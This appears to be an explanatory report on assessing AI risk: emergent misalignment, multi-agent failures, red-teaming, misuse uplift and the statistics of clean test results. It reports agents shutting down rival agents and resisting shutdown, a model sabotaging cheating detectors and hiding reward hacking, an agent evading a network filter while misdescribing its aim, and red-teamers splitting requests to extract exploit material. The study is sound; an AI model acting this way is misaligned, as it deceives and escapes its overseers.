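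In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why narrow training makes a model misaligned on some questions much more than on others. Before the training, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question, and could predict from this how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Testers might use such predictions to choose the questions most likely to expose a problem. The researchers also tried different training schedules, hoping the model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but found none that clearly achieved this.

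Fine-tuning on thousands of insecure programs is artificial, so it matters whether ordinary training has similar effects. Two experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had different results. Both concern "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from 2025, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating.

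The August 2026 Risk Report describes an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to pursue high scores. According to thezvi, this copy cheated more often when there seemed to be a score to win, even in kinds of task its training had not covered, though it sometimes declined to cheat. It often tried to hide the cheating if someone said they would check for it. Where nothing suggested a score or a grader, it still looked aligned. The experiments therefore do not show that a bad habit always spreads, and an assessor who finds reward hacking has to test how far it has spread in that particular model.

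### Agents that shut down their rivals

A model that behaves well alone can still cause trouble in a group. *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, describes a case of this from the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had assigned mathematics problems to several agents running its Mythos 5 model, and had mistakenly placed them in an environment where they shared files, tools and a limited allowance of calls to the model. The agents were working independently, but some shut down others that were using the same resources, and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

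Anthropic interpreted this as destructive action in pursuit of a goal that people had set. On that reading, the agents need not have had a survival instinct, because an agent that has been shut down cannot finish its mathematics. But a hospital would lose the same records whether an agent deleted them out of hostility or to free disk space. IT之家 adds that Anthropic did not explain exactly how the agents shut each other down. Without knowing that, or how many groups of agents did not fight, an outsider can't estimate how common the behaviour is.

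Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on similar conflicts. Researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies initially knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials for each model they tested.

All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference. Some copies disabled their rivals' accounts or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Others disguised their own programs to keep rivals from removing them. Most trials with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement.

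With Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce, but in some of these, one copy locked out the others and later restored their access. An assessor who recorded only how each trial ended would miss those lockouts, which might have done damage on a real system before access was restored. In several trials, the copies settled the conflict peacefully with a contest to choose the fastest program, but the losers gave up their assigned tasks without their users' agreement.

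Groups of agents can also fail when they aren't in conflict. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they didn't have one.

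In another test, groups of four AI agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, with the decisive facts split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, while groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%. The groups made mistakes because members did not share what only they knew, or because the others gave it too little weight. A hospital that used four such agents to review a prescription could miss a warning that one of them had seen.

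Even cautious behaviour can spread through a group of AI agents. According to IT之家, Anthropic asked some agents to find training data that would make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably not notice. One agent wrote in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety checks, and the others then also refused to work. A human supervisor took three days to notice that progress was slow. Anthropic called the incident worrying, even though many people would approve of the refusal, because a less welcome idea could spread in the same way.

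### How developers search for surprises

Developers can test a model during training by saving copies, called checkpoints, and running the same tests on each one. If the model starts cheating between two checkpoints, the developer can look for the cause in what it trained on during that period. These tests find only what they were designed to look for, and the final model may differ from the last checkpoint tested. For example, if a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95% after the last test, its chance of completing a ten-step task rises unnoticed from about 35% to 60%. thezvi notes that Anthropic's reviews before internal use rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints.

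Developers can also train a series of small models in the same way as the planned large one, plot their results and extend the curve. This takes little compute and can give warning before the large model exists. The method works best for skills that improve steadily and that testers can score in small steps. It's less reliable for accidental tendencies. In the insecure-code experiments, for example, the effect varied greatly from model to model.

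Once a working version of an AI system exists, people can try to make it misbehave without following a fixed list of questions, which is called open-ended "red-teaming". In Shapira, Sap and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A question-and-answer test could not have revealed most of this, because the failures depended on the agents' tools and on whose instructions they followed.

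Even twenty red-teamers can try only a tiny fraction of what users will do. A developer may get more from them by letting some choose where to look. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, separate agents that were each assigned a section of code found 21 flaws, while 45 agents that could talk to each other and look anywhere found 266. The second group did about four times as much work, so the totals are not directly comparable, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the assigned sections. But the two groups found only 12 flaws in common, which suggests that neither method can replace the other.

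Automated behavioural audits can test more situations than people can. One AI model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation. A developer can run thousands of these conversations in a day and examine the worst ones more closely. Invented situations can expose serious failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents in high-stakes scenarios. However, the auditing model, like any AI judge, may share the tested model's errors, and the tested model may behave better if it can tell that the situation is a test.

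Automated systems can also look for unexpected behaviour in real use, but people then have to review the alarms. thezvi describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. AI monitors flag suspicious activity, a second stage removes likely false alarms, and people read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests of this system it also discarded most of the real problems.

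Researchers can sometimes learn more by examining a model's internal activity than by reading what it writes. IT之家 reports that a Mythos 5 agent without permission to use the internet tried to fetch a web page, and a filter blocked the request. The agent then tried again with the address split into pieces that the filter would not recognise, and in its written reasoning it described this attempt as a harmless check of the connection. Anthropic used NLA to interpret the agent's internal activity and concluded that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the block.

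Examining a model's internal activity can therefore uncover a motive that does not appear in its written reasoning. This is much harder when nothing looks wrong. Anthropic had an obvious moment to examine because a request had been blocked. Without such a starting point, researchers have to search an enormous amount of internal activity, and they understand only part of it.

Testers need trials with several agents to find interaction effects. They can give the agents conflicting instructions or too few resources, and then change one condition at a time, as Anthropic did when it removed the private channel from the pricing game. Such trials can also reveal new abilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in one attack became more capable by sharing methods on a message board. Testing every combination is impossible, though,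 because ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three before testers vary the goals or the tools. Most of Anthropic's groups were copies of one model, which tend to act alike, so groups of different models may behave differently.

### Whether anyone can test for the unexpected

All these methods require some idea of what to look for. A red-teamer has to recognise a failure, and an auditing model needs instructions on what to score. Developers can reduce this problem in several ways.

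Anthropic's Risk Report tries to list the routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, instead of every possible misbehaviour. It names eight, including a model copying itself out of the company's control, planting weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of later models. Models with many different motives would have to use one of these few routes, so a developer can guard the routes without predicting the motive.

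thezvi objects that showing you have dealt with eight threats says little about a ninth, because you designed your defences with the eight in mind. The list would be better evidence if some of the threats had been kept secret from the people who built the defences. He also criticises the focus on intentional harm, since an AI system can do great damage as a side effect of pursuing something else.

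Developers can run a version of that secret test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them what it had been trained to do. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data. Exercises like this measure how good a search is, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

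Another approach is to look for the causes of bad behaviour in training. Anthropic uses a Mythos model to examine its training exercises and identify those that reward seeking power. This may reveal a bad tendency before the model shows it. thezvi warns that this works only if the model solves each exercise in the way its designers intended. A model can still learn to cheat from an exercise that looks harmless if the exercise is impossible to complete honestly.

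Besides known kinds of misconduct, monitors can flag anything they cannot explain, as thezvi recommends. In the case of the agents that refused to continue, an alarm about the unexplained pause in the group's work would have been useful. However, this approach produces many false alarms. If a monitor flagged one in 1,000 of a company's million weekly sessions, reviewers who could read 50 cases a week would see only 5% of the 1,000 alarms.

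A developer can also limit what its agents can do, whatever they turn out to be like. If each mathematics agent had had its own files, its own allowance and no power to stop other programs, the agents could not have shut each other down, even though nobody had predicted that they would try. This is the most dependable protection against behaviour nobody has imagined, but only if the limits are actually in place. As thezvi points out, Anthropic ran one set of tests 141,006 times with internet access it had not meant to provide, and discovered the mistake only when it reviewed its records.

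## Judging how much a model helps people who mean harm

In misuse, a person plans the harm and the model only has to help, unlike when AI agents shut down their rivals without anyone planning it. Assessors of misuse ask who would attempt an attack, which step stops them today, whether the model gets them past it, whether safeguards prevent the model from helping, and how much harm would follow.

### The attacker and the step that stops them

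How much a model helps depends on what its user lacks. Someone with no scientific training lacks both knowledge and practical skill. A group of science graduates may understand the theory but fail in the laboratory. A well-funded team can hire competent staff but may be unable to recruit one of the few people who could design a new weapon.

Suppose the group in the weapon scenario has to complete four steps. The invented figures below show its chance of completing each step if it has completed all the earlier ones.

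| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what to do | 50% | 75% |
| Get the materials | 5% | 5% |
| Make the weapon | 10% | 20% |
| Carry out the attack | 40% | 40% |
| **All four steps** | **0.1%** | **0.3%** |

The model triples the group's chance of success, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Help with knowledge is the easiest kind to test, but it can add the least in this example. Perfect knowledge could at most double the original chance, because the group already has a 50% chance of working out what to do. A model that removed every difficulty in making the weapon could raise the original chance tenfold.

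### What each kind of test can show

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, went through most of the tests that developers use. Knowledge tests cost the least to run. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, while experts averaged 0.221. A score like this is evidence mainly about the first step in the table. Specialists also write the test questions, whereas a novice might not know what to ask.

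Task tests give the model a longer piece of work, such as planning a complex process from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such tasks in virology, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. But a grading program can approve a plan that would fail in a real laboratory. Anthropic intends to drop another of its automated biology tests partly for this reason.

Task tests are more informative about cyberattacks, because the attacker's work also takes place on a computer. In one test, Mythos 5.1 started from known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser and had to write code that takes advantage of them (an exploit). It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test was still easier than a real attack, because it left out some of the browser's other defences.

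In expert red-teaming, specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help. Anthropic used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Experts can assess plans that nobody could safely carry out, but their ratings are opinions, which can differ widely in a small group.

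The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without AI models. These trials take months and cost far more than a knowledge test, so they are rare.

### The largest uplift trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled part of the process of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. When the study appeared in February 2026, it was the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory.

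*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices who answered questions and solved problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Forty-seven had scientific or technical backgrounds and worked either with models or without them. The other ten alternated between the two from task to task.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
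|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Type of work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and computer tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | Answers were more accurate with models |
| Ratio, with models to without | 0.79 | 4.16 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

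Both studies used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between generations of AI probably does not explain the contrast. The type of work is a better explanation, because a model can often answer a written question, but a participant in a laboratory still has to handle cells and equipment. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

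Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts on four sets of questions. Novices with models did better than the experts on three. The experts were not allowed to use models, so the comparison does not show how a novice with a model would do against an expert with one.

### Why the laboratory result leaves the question open

The laboratory trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, but this doesn't show that the models made no difference. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Given the confidence interval, the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues estimated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate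 from 5% to 10%.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

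These figures come from tests of mid-2025 models, so they cannot show how much Mythos 5.1, which came out more than a year after the trial began, would help. People may also get better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

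We also can't infer much from the result about people with training. Models often gave wrong details for one of the laboratory tasks, and novices struggled to recognise them. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch its errors. An experienced biologist might therefore gain more than a novice from the same model, but could also gain less, because the biologist already has many of the skills that a novice needs help with. Only a trial with trained participants would show which effect is larger.

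A clear positive result would also have had limits, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A real group would have to arrange all of this itself without attracting attention.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic had to reach a decision about Mythos 5.1 with evidence of this quality. It uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

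- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past the first threshold, CB-1, but short of the second. It says nobody can be fully confident that the model is past CB-1, but it had already treated less capable models as past that threshold as a precaution, so it did the same with this one. Anthropic considers the remaining risk at this level low, but not negligible, once its safeguards are in place.

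The evidence on CB-2 is mixed. In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and two teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise could not test that belief.

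Other results were less impressive. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas and tended to propose the same design whatever they asked. Its plans were optimistic, and it revised them only when someone objected. Some of its figures were guesses, and it sometimes misreported the findings of papers that it cited correctly. Anthropic concluded that a model with these faults could not replace a leading specialist.

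*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. With so few chemists, one more opinion could change the findings considerably. Most of the red-teamers used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals, and the company suspects the faults were somewhat worse in that version. If so, the exercise made the released model look less capable than it is.

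A model can also add to the danger well before it reaches CB-2, which depends on whether the model can replace a rare expert. Anthropic put the earlier Mythos 5 below this threshold as well, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Because of this doubt, Anthropic made its safeguards depend less on its judgment of the model's capability. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra limits on advanced biology that it had given Mythos 5, even though it had judged both to be below CB-2. This is sensible when nobody can tell whether a model is above or below a threshold, because it reduces the damage from a mistaken judgment. The drawback is that legitimate scientists have to go through a vetting programme to get full access.

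### Testing safeguards against someone who can try again

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* divides current practice into five measures: filtering the training data, training the model further to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release. Claude Fable 5.1 combines some of these measures. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards for the general public. To block cyberattacks, one detector examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block them.

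Testers try to get past such defences and often report how frequently a single attempt succeeds, as in Gray Swan's figure of 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and chemical weapons. Real attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.057)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 50. However, attempts are rarely independent, because a trick that has just failed will often fail again. In the extreme case, 5.7% of the attacks might work every time and the rest never, so an attacker who kept repeating one of the rest would never succeed. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so testers also need to measure how often an attacker succeeds after 10 or 100 varied attempts.

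An attacker may need more than one success. Suppose a project needs 20 answers, and the attacker makes up to 50 independent attempts at each. The chance of getting all 20 is about 34%. But if the attacker finds a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on almost any question, one success is enough for all of them.

Monitoring also changes the odds of success. If the developer has a 50% chance of noticing each failed attempt and closing the attacker's account, the attacker has only about an 11% chance of succeeding before the account closes. With ten accounts, that chance rises to 68%, so it matters how easily a banned user can return.

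Anthropic tests Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards using another AI model that plays an attacker and learns from its failures. The attacker can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times. It can see when a request has been blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The attack counts only if it achieves a specific goal in a closed test environment. This test is much closer to a real attack than a list of single prompts. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as its predecessor.

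Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they got useful material by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless. In four of those sessions, they then completed an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. Even so, the sessions show why tests should let an attacker combine models, since a real attacker could.

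A break rate also leaves out how serious each break is. Anthropic therefore considers how much the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A method that works 1% of the time but spreads online could do more harm than one that works 20% of the time for a single expert.

### Models whose safeguards users can remove

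All of this assumes that the attacker has to go through the developer. That is true of a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's own app or programming interface. But anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, discusses the problem of "abliterated" models, open-weight models whose guardrails someone has removed. A break rate means very little for these models, and the developer cannot close an attacker's account or take the model back.

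Open weights allow private use and independent safety research, but they also spread dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart tested Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

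The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A closed model's safeguards may therefore keep a new and dangerous cyber skill from determined attackers for only about half a year.

A developer of an open-weight model can still try to leave out the dangerous ability. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

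To measure the effect of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot tested whether models could find and exploit software flaws. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the older K3 solved 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

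The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept most of the ability it had gained over K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. That training would have raised the score by about 57 percentage points without the cuts, and it still raised it by about 48 with them. Much of the increase probably came from general programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a coding model.

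The difference matters even less to an attacker with several targets. If three flaws are available and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of exploiting at least one falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. Someone with the weights might also restore some of the lost skill by training the model on the missing material.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the closed model Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. So even if Moonshot kept its promise about the absolute frontier, it still raised the level of attack that people can attempt without any safeguards.

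### How much harm follows

The assessor can now combine the answers. A model can improve the chances of people who would have attacked anyway, and it can encourage others to try:

Added harm = (existing attempts × change in chance of success × damage) + (added attempts × new chance of success × damage)

Suppose five groups a year would attempt an attack without the model, and five more try because the model makes it look possible. As in the earlier table, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. A successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. The existing groups account for 5 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 10 added deaths a year, and the new groups for 5 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 15, for a total of 25.

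Successful attacks would go from about one every 200 years to one every 33 years. Nearly every year would still have none, so even decades without a successful attack would not show that the estimate was wrong.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try anyway | 5 | 2 to 10 | 19 to 35 |
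| Extra groups | 5 | 0 to 20 | 10 to 70 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% | 5 to 95 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10 to 100,000 | 0.25 to 2,500 |

The estimate depends most on how much damage an attack would do, because an epidemic is so much worse than a failed pathogen release. Analysts can at least study past accidents, attacks and outbreaks to estimate that damage. They know least about how many extra groups would attempt an attack because of the model. Uplift trials cannot measure this, because they recruit volunteers and give them a task.

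If only 40% of groups get past the model's safeguards, the average chance of success is 0.18% and the added deaths fall from 25 to 13 a year. For an open-weight model, the assessor should assume that every competent group gets past the safeguards.

The calculation also depends on what attackers could use instead. If a freely available model already raises their chance to 0.25%, a new model that raises it to 0.3% adds very little. This is a fair argument for a single release, but it can obscure the combined effect of many. Ten releases that each add 0.02 percentage points would also take the chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, and every developer could say its own model made almost no difference.

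Ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, consists of many attacks that each do limited damage. Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $200,000, and a model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. That adds $200 million in damage. Another 50,000 attempts at the new rate would add $300 million more. Police and insurance records could help an assessor check these inputs. But California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this harm, because no single attack causes close to $1 billion in damage.

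### Whether developers exaggerate the risk

Critics who think developers overstate misuse risk can cite the laboratory trial, in which models that did very well on biology tests did not clearly improve novices' hands-on work. Developers also classify models as past a threshold as a precaution, which readers may mistake for proof of danger. The resulting restrictions interfere with ordinary science. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model on a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Companies that sell only closed models also gain commercially if governments come to see open-weight models as too dangerous.

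The opposite argument is that the testing method makes danger easy to miss. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, points out that if a developer needs strong evidence to declare a threshold crossed, weak tests will tend to lead it to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed. The article suggests intermediate warning levels that would require caution before the evidence is conclusive. The LessWrong review adds that Anthropic may not have drawn out the model's full ability in one automated test. Safeguards can also be weaker in use than developers hope. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

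The argument that tests overstate how much a model helps is most convincing for novices who need laboratory skills, at least with models from 2025. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, where the tests resemble the real work and models' scores have risen quickly. For trained scientists, there is no good evidence either way. A randomised trial that gave them a current model would help most, but it would have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, and the organisers might have to keep some of the results secret.

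## How much a clean test result proves

A model that writes a working exploit during a test can write exploits, but if a model fails, the testers know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and time limit. A better prompt or another thousand attempts might have succeeded. Release decisions still depend heavily on clean results, in which a model never completed the attack or never gave the harmful answer. An assessor therefore has to work out how likely the test was to reveal a problem if one existed.

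### Lower bounds and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers drew out everything the model can do. A model that fails a test may pass it after more training, with better software or with a few examples in the prompt.

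Even the lower bound applies only to the task tested. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may do better or worse on real attacks, which aren't drawn from it.

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that an assessor of misuse only needs to know what attackers could get out of the model, not the true upper bound of what it can do. Evaluators can find this out if they are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. They often have advantages, such as a version of the model without refusal training and permission to fine-tune it on the dangerous task. If a skilled team with those advantages can't get useful help with a nerve agent, a small group of amateurs probably can't either.

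Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluators are thorough enough. The advantage also disappears if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, and a government's experts may be better than the evaluators. The reply is weakest for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. Fine-tuning can help reveal skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting a known kind of software flaw, but nobody can write training examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

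Clean results still have some value. A thousand failed attempts by a capable team are better evidence than one failed attempt by a novice, and statistics can quantify part of the difference.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester runs n independent trials that represent those uses. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

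(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could be zero or as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials.

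| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 10 |

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million uses, a developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 47 million trials. If the grading program misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many trials to rule out the same failure rate.

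The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a hospital tests its prescribing tool on 1,000 patient records, and 2% of the patients have weak kidneys. Even if the tool makes no errors, the test covers only 20 such patients, so the error rate for them could still be as high as 14%. Testing 20 patients would almost certainly have revealed the 30% error rate in the hospital scenario, but if the rate were 5%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

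The rule of three doesn't work for misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. A phrasing that gets past the safeguards might never appear in 30 million ordinary conversations, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### Why near-duplicate prompts count for less

Testers often write templates and produce many prompts from each by changing names or wording. Suppose they write 100 templates with 10 variants each, or 1,000 prompts. If the model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others from that template safely too, so the 1,000 results are not independent.

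The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel also works here. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, ten variants are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent trials, and the whole test is equivalent to about 180. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean result then rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%, or about 1.6 million failures in 100 million uses.

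Writing more variants of each template hardly helps. With 100 variants of each, the testers would have 10,000 prompts, equivalent to about 200 independent trials. If they instead doubled the number of templates and used ten variants of each, they would have the equivalent of about 360 independent trials.

The calculation is rough when failures are very rare. A clean test has no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so the assessor has to use results from an older model or a similar test that did produce failures.

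### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers who build flight-control software have had to deal with very low failure rates for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

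Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

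Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer can give it a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failure only after seeing a billion clean hours, or with very strong reasons for confidence before the test.

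A good track record is one possible reason. But if all n products of a development process so far have been safe, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next product is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all ten products so far have been safe, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of being unsafe. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but developers usually release a new AI model because it can do things the old ones could not.

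Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a track record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long clean period after each repair. Similarly, retraining a model to remove a bad behaviour may introduce new faults, so the earlier model's clean trials count for less and the retrained model needs a long clean test of its own.

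According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

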